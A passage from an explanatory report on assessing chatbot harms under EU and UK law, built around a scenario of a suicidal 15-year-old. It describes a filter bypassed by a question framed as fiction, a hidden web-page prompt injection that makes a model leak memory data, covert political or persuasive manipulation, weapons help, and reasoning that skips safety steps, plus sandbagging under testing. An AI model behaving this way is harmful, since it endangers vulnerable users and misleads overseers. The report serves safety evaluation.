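6. She asks a question about suicide and says it is for a short story. The filter checks each message separately and lets this one through as fiction. The model answers it.
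7. She attempts suicide and is seriously injured or dies.

Children of the Digital Age describes a similar change from homework to friendship in a fictional case, in which a pupil finishes a maths exercise and then asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them. The group also reports that Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. In step 4, each reply could pass a filter even though two hours of such replies leave the girl more isolated.

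The chatbot fails by agreeing with the user and by answering a disguised question. These failures need separate tests, each run after hours of conversation and with weeks of stored memories.

Step 5 is the hardest to prove, but without it the scenario might show only that a girl who was already suicidal happened to be using a chatbot. Some users in her position would come to harm anyway, and others may be alive because of the crisis line in step 3. The scenario therefore has to include what the chatbot changed. In this case, she did not wake her mother, and she got an answer she should not have had.

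The provider should also write variants of this scenario. In one, the girl enters an adult's date of birth, so the instructions for users under 18 don't apply, and the example service cannot detect this. In another, the filter ends the conversation as soon as she mentions death, leaving her alone at two in the morning. Because the safeguard causes the harm in this second variant, that harm needs its own entry in the list.

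### Five shorter scenarios

- **False medical advice.** A man asks about chest pain, and the chatbot tells him to call an ambulance. He suggests indigestion, then a pulled muscle, and the chatbot comes round to his view. He goes to bed and reaches hospital too late to prevent lasting heart damage.
- **Sexual images.** A pupil uploads a classmate's photograph and words the request so that the picture tool produces a nude image. He posts it in a group chat, and she stops going to school.
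- **Leaked personal data.** A woman has told the chatbot about her HIV treatment. She later asks it to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions. The model follows them and sends details from its memory to the page's owner, who blackmails her.
- **Manipulation.** Before an election, an employee secretly edits the system prompt so that the chatbot favours one party whenever users mention prices. Enough voters change their minds to affect a close result.
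- **Help with weapons.** Somebody with a little scientific training tries to make a biological weapon and keeps failing. The model solves each problem because it looks like ordinary laboratory work, and the person gets past the point where they would have given up.

As a counterpart to the sexual images scenario, a chatbot could show sexual material to a child. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Novi, a companion chatbot provider with at least 100,000 monthly UK users, had the age checks the law requires for pornographic material.

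### What the persuasion experiments add

Evidence can be strong for one step of a scenario and weak for another, as recent research on manipulation shows. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved people's views on political issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. When the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The length of a chatbot's replies may therefore affect the risk of manipulation, so it belongs in the description of the service.

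Participants in those conversations had been given an issue to discuss. To test whether such conversations would arise in ordinary use, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The researchers expected nearly everyone in this group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and topic suggestions to the home page, and by the end 60% had encountered it.

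Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that measure. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Only 60% of the covert group encountered the subject, but that explains only part of the gap. On the researchers' broader attitude scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If all of it came from that 60%, their views moved by about 0.034 ÷ 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, about a sixth of the 0.36 produced by the open conversation.

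Manipulation belongs on the list of harms, though an assessor who read only Velez and colleagues might drop it. The covert chatbot was instructed to raise the subject at most once in a relevant session, but a dishonest employee could set a looser limit. Exposure also nearly doubled within three weeks of two small design changes, which a provider could make for innocent reasons. An assessor who read only Hackenburg and colleagues might instead overestimate the risk by assuming that every user is exposed to expert persuasion.

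### One scenario under five laws

The conversation with the 15-year-old is a different legal risk under each law:

| Law | The risk to assess | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| EU product safety | Injury to a vulnerable consumer during foreseeable use, including use for hours | Whether a browser chatbot is a product |
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Harm from storing what she confided and using it to shape later replies | Whether the answer in step 6 counts, since the model might have given it without any stored data |
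| AI Act, Article 55 | Large-scale harm to public mental health, if it is specific to the most advanced models | Whether more capable models make the harm worse |
| Digital Services Act | Negative effects on minors and mental well-being across the EU | Whether the duty covers conversations with no web search |
| Online Safety Act | Illegal content that encourages or assists suicide, and legal content that is harmful to children | Whether an answer written without a search is covered |

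Under the AI Act, the provider could have to report a death from a harm that it had been entitled to leave out of its list of systemic risks. It might reasonably leave out this scenario, as it might the fasting plan. But the Code tells signatories to send the AI Office an initial report within ten days of learning that their model's involvement led to a death.

Writing the scenario once, with a short note for each law, is safer than having five teams write five versions. Separate versions are likely to become inconsistent, and a regulator that obtained two of them could ask why one rated the same conversation high risk and the other rated it low risk.

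### A fixed list or an open search

A fixed list is easy to use and check. A provider cannot quietly leave out an awkward subject, and a regulator can compare two companies' assessments line by line. But harms outside the list may get no attention. Of the six scenarios above, only manipulation and help with weapons clearly match any of the four risks the Code specifies.

An open search can find the others but has no natural end. With ten uses, six user groups and eight design features, the example service has 480 combinations. Writing a full scenario for each, at half a day apiece, would take one person 240 working days, or about a year. The provider could instead write two lines on each combination, merge those that describe the same harm and write full scenarios for the most serious. Snap's accepted DPIA for My AI listed just seven risks, but it had to satisfy only data protection law.

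Two teams that list harms separately can estimate roughly how many they have both missed. Suppose one lists 60 harms and the other 50, with 40 on both lists. The second team found 40 of the first team's 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the harms, the total is 50 ÷ 2/3 = 75. The teams have found 70 between them, so about five are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because people with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things. A second team that included a youth worker and a nurse would be a better check than another group of engineers.

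The Code requires both an open search for harms and the use of the legal lists. For the example service, the open search should come first, because people who start from a list may stop when they reach the end of it. The provider should also record any harm it drops and why. For instance, it might drop emotional dependence because few people use voice for long.

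## Gathering evidence from tests and from real use

Each step in the scenario of the suicidal 15-year-old needs its own evidence. Before launch, a provider can test whether its chatbot answers a disguised question about suicide. The provider needs records of real use to learn how many teenagers talk to the chatbot late at night. Neither tests nor records can easily show whether a conversation stopped a girl from waking her mother.

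### Choices to make before testing

The provider has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole service. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that the company runs its tests for disallowed content with filters and other outer safeguards switched off, to see how the model itself behaves. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections switched on. The example service needs both kinds of test, because in step 6 of the scenario the outcome depends on the model once the filter has let the girl's question through.

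The test should also copy the girl's circumstances: a stated age of 15, weeks of stored memories, a voice conversation and the system prompt for users under 18.

The provider then defines what counts as a failure. The criteria have to cover omissions as well as harmful statements. Otherwise, a chatbot that stopped urging the girl to tell an adult but said nothing harmful would pass.

Finally, as with the risk limit in ISO 14971, the provider writes down in advance which result would change its decision.

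### Fixed questions and fixed conversations

The cheapest test uses a fixed set of messages. The model answers each one, and a grader marks the answer as acceptable or not. Once the set exists, the provider can run it overnight on each new version of the model and compare the scores.

A test item can also be a long conversation in which the model being tested writes only the last reply. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 describes very long test conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. These tests measure whether a new model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong, but not how often it would let one go wrong.

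A score on difficult test cases does not show how often a chatbot fails in real use. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol met the company's standards in 80.8% of the eating disorder cases. OpenAI chose difficult cases on purpose, so this does not mean that 19% of teenagers' conversations about dieting go wrong. The previous model scored 63.5%, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences from earlier models in these tests. If that includes the 17-point gap on eating disorders, the test set may contain only a few dozen conversations.

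### Simulated conversations

In a simulated conversation, a second language model plays the user and responds to what the chatbot says. The closest published match to the 15-year-old's scenario is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test that twelve US clinicians helped design. It has 106 starting situations and 983 variants. GPT-5.6 Terra played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in conversations of up to 20 exchanges.

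When a chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as agreeing or refusing to talk to a parent. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the researchers could see how much the teenager's reaction mattered.

Researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, about half with an added system prompt that gave the user's age range and asked for extra care. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without the prompt and 24.9% with it. A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of the same situation, so these figures are higher than the share of individual conversations that went wrong.

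The prompt cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. An average across all criteria would have hidden that difference.

The results also support step 4 of the scenario, in which the girl rejects the advice to tell an adult. A teenager's refusal of outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt, but by only 1.6 points with it. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. In 6% of the cases examined, this reasoning mentioned the risk but contained a plan to skip or delay a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had refused. One example reads: "Doesn't want to push counseling immediately since user already declined it."

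Expert time is the main resource needed, since clinicians reviewed and refined the criteria over 11 rounds. Treating the simulated teenager as a real one would be a mistake. Clinicians rated a sample of the conversations for realism, but no teenagers did.

Twenty exchanges is also short. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used the same length because most conversations in its pilot tests had settled by about turn 15. But at one exchange every 30 seconds, the girl and the chatbot would have 360 exchanges in three hours. A simulated user may settle because it has run out of new things to say, and a distressed teenager might not run out.

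An assessor should also check whether a score counts replies or conversations. In OpenAI's simulated tests, which count replies, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm. If every reply had the same independent 9.9% chance of failing, about 88% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower, but the published score is not enough to calculate how much lower.

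### Expert attackers and human participants

For expert adversarial testing, often called red teaming, the provider could recruit a child psychiatrist, a youth worker and someone experienced in disguising harmful requests. They can find failures that a fixed test doesn't cover. Software can extend the search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching automatically for ways around the model's safeguards.

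The number of failures found depends on the testers' skill and time, so it cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter failures. Two weeks of unsuccessful attacks also do not prove that the chatbot is safe, since a more skilled team might have succeeded quickly.

Only studies with human participants measure what a chatbot does to people. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) includes advice on uplift studies, which typically compare people who have help from a model with people who don't. Such studies are slow and expensive, as the eight-week persuasion experiment with 3,160 people shows. Their results may also lead assessors to assume that vulnerable people will react as healthy volunteers did.

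The provider cannot ethically give suicidal teenagers a chatbot that might make them worse. It could instead recruit volunteers with ordinary worries, compare two versions that it has good reason to think are safe, and measure whether one makes the volunteers less willing to talk to somebody they trust. The result would be indirect evidence about step 5, in which the girl decides not to wake her mother.

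### Scoring the conversations

Clinicians or other experts usually write the scoring criteria, and a language model then applies them to far more conversations than people could read. Three clinicians who each spent 45 minutes on every one of 300 long transcripts would need 675 hours in total. If they read only 60 and a model graded all 300, they would need 135 hours, and their grades on those 60 could be compared with the model's to check whether it grades as they would.

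One public set of criteria is *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. It asks whether the chatbot:

- notices possible risk;
- asks about it directly;
- guides the user to human help;
- is supportive without endorsing harmful ideas;
- respects the limits of what an AI should do.

Simple percentages can exaggerate how well graders agree. Suppose two graders ignore the transcripts and each mark 90% of them safe at random. They will still agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore use measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

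Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Agreement among the clinicians had an alpha of 0.77, and agreement between the grading model and their consensus had an alpha of 0.81. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, so clinicians with different training might agree less.

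Mock and colleagues' grading model matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 judgements, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgements about the quality of a reply, alpha was 0.66, below the 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues treat as reliable. The large differences that Mock and colleagues found are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages they report.

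A model's ratings may measure something clinicians dispute, even if they match clinicians' ratings as closely as those match each other. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the correlation between a clinician's ratings and the model's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. A provider with results like these should have clinicians discuss the disputed replies and clarify the criteria before it relies on the scores.

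### OpenAI's 2025 tests and what followed

OpenAI published an unusually full set of results when it updated ChatGPT in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports three kinds of evidence for each subject: automated scores, figures for real use, and clinicians' assessments. The first two compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with an older model, GPT-4o.

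| Subject | Automated score, before and after | Fall in undesired replies, according to clinicians | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% | 80% |

The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

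For suicide and self-harm, failures in the automated test fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% drop, close to the estimated 65% in real use. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% drop, much larger than the improvement in real use. One likely reason is that the psychosis test was new. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. An old model will score poorly on a test made from its own failures, which makes the next model's improvement look larger.

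OpenAI has since added tests in which simulated users respond to the chatbot. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on self-harm in these tests than the model it replaced (90.1%, down from 96.7%), but a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

The simulated users may have been more difficult than real ones. Filters may have caught bad replies in the trial but not in the test, or the trial may have been too small to detect a change in the rate of a rare event. A provider could repeat the simulated test with the filters on. Until it can explain the difference, it has no good reason to prefer the more comforting result.

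Another new method replays real conversations. OpenAI removes the last reply from a recent conversation, has the new model write a replacement, and estimates how often the replacements break its rules. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were much larger. In July 2026 OpenAI used the method to forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. These figures estimate how often replies break the rules in ordinary use, which scores on difficult questions do not measure.

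The method cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If each of the example service's 60 million monthly EU users sent 100 messages a month, a failure at that rate would occur 30,000 times in that month. Because the method replaces only one reply, it may also miss a chatbot that gives in gradually over a two-hour conversation, although in early experiments OpenAI found little benefit in replaying several turns.

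### What Appendix 3 of the Code requires

The most detailed legal text on testing is Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. It binds signatories only for systemic risks, which may not include the 15-year-old's scenario, but a provider can use it as a checklist for other harms. It requires tests to meet three standards:

- **Internal validity.** The result is accurate within the test itself. A signatory can support this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, graders who do not know which model they are grading, and test questions kept out of the training data.
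- **External validity.** The result is a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. The signatory might record how the test differs from real use, for instance that the simulated girl typed while a real one would speak.
- **Reproducibility.** Other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. For a chatbot, this means keeping the exact model version and system prompt, even after the provider has replaced them.

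The appendix also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do or tends to do. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must give it at least the tools it will have in real use. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that in some tests related to weapons, developers report results based on five attempts at each task, since a determined attacker would not stop after one.

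The right test settings depend on the harm. OpenAI tests dangerous capabilities at its models' highest reasoning effort, to find the upper limit, but runs its safety tests at the lowest setting because most conversations use it. Testing the scenario with the girl likewise requires the service's ordinary settings, along with a long conversation.

The more the provider's conclusion depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it. If a filter is the only reason for accepting the risk in step 6, the provider must try hard to get past that filter and consider whether it could become less effective later.

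The testing team needs technical skill and knowledge of the subject. The appendix's suggested qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised test, or three years' work in the field. A team of only engineers would therefore be poorly suited to assessing suicide risk. The team must also have enough computing power, the system prompt, and suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with few or no safeguards.

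Testing also needs enough time. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most systemic risks. That is four weeks, a long time for a company that updates its chatbot every month or two. But the Code lets signatories reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a small update does not always require a full new one.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A signatory can go without them if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

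An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management. A firm that earned most of its income from one provider would struggle to meet that definition. The provider must not store or analyse the evaluator's test conversations without permission, which makes it harder to train the model on the evaluator's questions.

### Conversation logs and the limits of privacy law

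A random sample of logs is the best source for estimating how often something happens. A sample of conversations flagged by a detector contains more failures for experts to study, but the provider must also read some unflagged conversations to learn what the detector misses. The grading step in *VERA-MH* works on real conversations as well as simulated ones, so a provider can apply the same criteria to both.

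Because conversations about suicide contain health data, the provider needs an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing such data, such as explicit consent, and may process only what is necessary for its purpose. These rules also apply when software reads the conversations, because automated analysis is processing. The provider's data protection impact assessment should therefore cover the safety checks themselves.

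OpenAI replays conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removes identifying details first. For its July 2026 forecast, it also excluded conversations that went beyond text, which probably left out voice. If the example service worked the same way, its logs would leave out the most dangerous part of the girl's evening.

People who refuse may also differ from those who agree. Suppose 30% of users refuse, and 0.30% of them mention suicide in a given week, compared with 0.15% of the others. The true rate is then 0.195%, but the rate in the logs is 0.15%. Teenagers may be especially hard to include, because in some EU countries a 15-year-old needs a parent's permission before a provider can rely on consent, and those who are hiding their conversations from their parents are unlikely to ask for it.

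A provider could reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by having software count conversations and report only totals, while a few trained clinicians read a small sample with names and places removed. Privacy is a strong reason to read as little as possible, but a provider that reads nothing is unlikely to notice if its chatbot is isolating teenagers.

### Complaints, incidents, test accounts and researchers

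Complaints can reveal a problem that nobody predicted, and one detailed letter from a parent may be enough to write a new scenario. But complaints cannot show how often a problem occurs, and the girl has no reason to complain because she feels understood in step 4.

Incident reports start from the harm, but the provider may never learn of that harm if the family does not know about the conversations. The Code therefore directs signatories to look beyond their own records, at police and media reports, social media and research. A full report must set out the chain of events, the model's outputs and any relevant near misses. Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than deaths. In this scenario, a near miss would be a conversation in which the chatbot answered the disguised question but the girl then told a friend.

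Test accounts show how the whole service behaves, with its current filters, memory and age rules. A tester could open accounts with a stated age of 15, use them for homework for a month and then begin a difficult conversation. The results show what the service does when a user acts in a certain way, but not how many users act like that. Such a test is also slow, and the provider may change the model before it ends.

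Outside researchers can check a provider's figures but rarely have access to private conversations. The Code requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to the model after release, and a signatory's disclosure rules normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Public data can partly replace private logs. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. Researchers could use forecasts this accurate to challenge a provider's estimate that is ten times too low, but not to settle a small disagreement.

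### How often people bring a crisis to a chatbot

The best-known published rates come from OpenAI's October 2025 work. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Platformer calculated that 0.07% of them came to 560,000 people. By the same calculation, 1.2 million people would have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent each week.

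If the same rates held for the example service's 10 million weekly UK users, each week about 15,000 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent and 7,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. Among its 800,000 UK users aged 13 to 17, 1,200 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, but teenagers may differ from ChatGPT's users as a whole.

Rare events are hard to count because even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users. Nearly half would be false alarms, and the detector would miss 200 people at risk. OpenAI acknowledges this problem but did not publish its detector's error rates. The weekly suicide figure also counts only explicit signs, so it may leave out users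 who only hint.

These rates measure how many people bring a crisis to the chatbot, not how many it harms. Multiplying the 0.15% by the 9% of replies that failed OpenAI's suicide test would be wrong, because the test used cases chosen for their difficulty. The provider needs a failure rate for ordinary conversations about suicide, which it can get only by sampling real ones.

### An evidence plan for the 15-year-old

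Suppose the provider of the example service wants to release a new model with memory and unlimited voice conversations for users aged 13 to 17. The table shows what the provider could write down before testing. The thresholds are invented, and a provider would have to justify its own.

| Question | Evidence | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| How many teenagers have long conversations about distress? | Automated counts from permitted logs; clinicians read some flagged and some unflagged conversations | More than one in 1,000 teenage users a week: limit voice sessions for this age group before release |
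| Does the chatbot keep encouraging her to seek help after she refuses? | 300 simulated three-hour conversations with a month of memories; clinicians grade 60 and a model grades all | It gives up, or presents itself as a substitute for her family, in more than three conversations: no unlimited voice for teenagers |
| Does it answer the disguised question about suicide? | Expert attackers and simulated users, with the filter on and then off | One dangerous answer with the filter on: delay the release |
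| Does the filter abandon her? | The same conversations, graded for what happens after the filter acts | It ends any conversation without offering immediate help: redesign the filter |
| Does the chatbot make teenagers less willing to confide in people? | A supervised study of volunteers with ordinary worries, comparing versions with and without memory | A clear fall in willingness with memory on: switch memory off by default for this age group |
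| Do the results hold after release? | 50 prepared test accounts a month, complaints, incidents and near misses | One confirmed dangerous answer: restrict the feature and reassess |

Even if none of the 300 simulated conversations failed, the true failure rate could be close to one in 100, so the provider could not describe the risk as one in a million. The study of volunteers is the weakest part of the plan, because teenagers with ordinary worries may not react as a suicidal girl would. If the study found no effect, the provider should still treat step 5 as possible.

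The provider should also decide in advance what to do if the results conflict. If the simulated girl often receives dangerous advice but the test accounts do not, a cautious rule would be to act on the worse result until somebody can explain the difference.

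## Estimating likelihood and severity from the evidence

Suppose the provider of the example service runs 3,000 simulated conversations about suicide and the chatbot passes every one. A test can miss rare failures, so the provider cannot put the failure rate at zero. But it can calculate the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with this result, and then how many failures a week that rate would produce.

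### The rule of three

If a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that it passes n independent conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

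For 3,000 conversations, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The provider then multiplies this bound by the number of relevant conversations. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same method to estimate failures across a whole deployment. At ChatGPT's estimated rate of 0.15%, 15,000 of the example service's weekly UK users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each has one relevant conversation a week, the upper bound is 15 failures a week. The true number may well be lower, so the provider should write "up to 15".

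The rule works only when there are no failures. A single failure in 3,000 conversations raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 24 failures a week. If the provider finds a failure and adjusts the model until it passes, it also cannot apply the rule to a clean rerun of the same conversations. It has fitted the model to those conversations, so it needs new ones.

### Correcting for similar tests and missed failures

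The 3,000 conversations are probably not independent. The provider might have written 300 scenarios and made ten variants of each by changing the girl's name, her school or the wording. A chatbot that handles one variant well will probably handle the other nine well too, so the ten variants give less information than ten unrelated conversations.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a standard correction called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Dividing the 3,000 conversations by 5.5 gives an effective sample of about 545, which raises the bound to 3/545 = 0.55%, or 83 failures a week.

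Kaur considers this a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate. With that model and the same figures, the bound is about 51 a week. The correlation matters more than the choice of model, since the bound is 15 a week if the correlation is 0 and 150 if it is 1. The provider can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so it would have to derive it from an older model that failed more often or assume a high value. The cautious choice of bound here is 83 a week.

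The grader may also miss failures. If it catches 80% of them, the provider has to divide the bound by 0.8, which gives 103 failures a week. The provider can measure that percentage by mixing in conversations that clinicians have already marked as failures and counting how many the grader flags.

| Assumption | Calculation | Upper bound on failures a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent conversations, perfect grader | 15,000 × 3/3,000 | 15 |
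| 300 scenarios in ten variants, correlation 0.5 | 15,000 × 3/545 | 83 |
| The same, with a grader that catches 80% of failures | 83/0.8 | 103 |

The provider must also say what it is counting, such as prompts or replies. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful reply. A reader cannot work out from this what share of the 1,640 replies were harmful, which matters because replies are what users receive.

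An expert attacker who adapts each message to the last reply has run only one trial, even after 100 messages. If ten experts each make one unsuccessful attempt, the upper bound on the success rate of such attempts is still about 26%.

### Showing fewer than one failure a week

To bring the bound below one failure a week, the provider would have to show a failure rate under one in 15,000. That takes 3 × 15,000 = 45,000 independent, perfectly graded conversations with no failures.

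Running 45,000 test conversations would be easier than writing and grading them. At 360 exchanges per three-hour conversation, they would contain about 16 million exchanges, far fewer than the service handles in a week if each UK user sends even a few messages. But the provider would need 45,000 scenarios that differ in ways that matter, and clinicians would need 33,750 hours to grade the transcripts at 45 minutes each. A language model could do most of the grading only if it missed almost nothing.

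Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of language models to create unsafe versions that fail much more often. They sampled replies from the unsafe versions and corrected for the difference, so a harmful reply that was 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counted as one thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

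The method estimates how often a given question produces a harmful reply, so the provider would still need to test a wide range of scenarios. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions and small open models, and it may work less well on a three-hour conversation.

### What the estimate assumes

The figure of 103 assumes one relevant conversation per user. If each of the 15,000 people had three, the bound would be 309. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If each UK user of the example service sent 25 messages a week, 125,000 messages a week would contain such signs, or about eight for each of the 15,000 people. Each person's messages could belong to one long conversation or several, and some of the 125,000 could come from people who only hint and so fall outside the 15,000. The provider can find the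 number of conversations only by counting them in its own logs.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Answering the 15-year-old's disguised question is probably rarer and more dangerous than no longer encouraging her to seek help, so each kind of failure needs its own estimate.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Kaur points out that without this assumption, a clean test puts no limit on failures in real use, because all the failures could occur in a kind of conversation the test leaves out. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries and found that the prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks.

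Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A test written in tidy sentences may therefore not predict well how the chatbot replies when a tired teenager types the same question. If the test scenarios are harder than real conversations, the estimated bound on the probability of a harmful reply will be too high.

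Replaying real conversations reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's replay method, reports that forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates seen after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If the example service's provider used this method and forecast ten failures a week, an ordinary error could mean as many as 50 actual failures, and an error as large as the worst one could mean about 210.

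For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates had hardly changed. Of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half, replaying conversations gave the better forecast in 8. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a provider most needs a forecast.

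### From failures to injuries

In ISO 14971's terms, the test helps estimate P1 but not P2, the chance that a failure leads to harm. Suppose one failure in 200 led to a serious injury or death that would not otherwise have happened. Then 103 failures a week would cause about 27 such cases a year (103 × 52/200). If the rate were one in 2,000, there would be about three a year, and if it were one in 20, about 270.

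Tests of the chatbot cannot narrow that range. The provider could spend months lowering the bound from 103 to 15, a sevenfold improvement, and its medical estimate would still be uncertain by a factor of 100. Part of the budget would be better spent on clinicians and suicide researchers, who can say which failures are most likely to change what somebody does.

The provider also has to grade how bad each outcome is. A four-level scale for the example service could be distress that passes within days, treatment by a doctor, admission to hospital, and permanent disability or death. Harms other than injury need equivalent descriptions. Whether revealing somebody's HIV treatment is as bad as a week in hospital is a value judgement, and the provider should record who made it.

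Severity and likelihood must refer to the same outcome, and it was unclear whether they did in Snap's rating for sensitive data. The choice of outcome can change the likelihood greatly. Up to one UK user in about 1,900 would be affected each year if the assessment counts failures, compared with one in about 370,000 if it counts serious injuries and deaths, using the one-in-200 figure.

### Risk matrices and their faults

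A risk matrix combines the two grades into one rating. This invented example shows part of a larger matrix, with severity measured in days of illness for each person harmed:

| Yearly likelihood for each user | Moderate: under 10 days | Serious: 10 to 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible:** between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 | Medium | High |
| **Unlikely:** below 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium |

The matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose that each year bad advice about chest pain makes one user in 12,500 ill for an average of 500 days, and fasting plans make one user in 5,000 ill for an average of 20 days. The matrix rates the first risk medium (unlikely, serious) and the second high (possible, serious). But among a million users, the advice about chest pain causes 80 × 500 = 40,000 days of illness, ten times as many as the 200 × 20 = 4,000 days caused by the fasting plans.

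The ranking goes wrong because the bands are wide. Each band covers a hundredfold range, so two risks in the "high" cell could differ by a factor of almost 10,000. Narrower bands would help, but the evidence may not be precise enough to support them.

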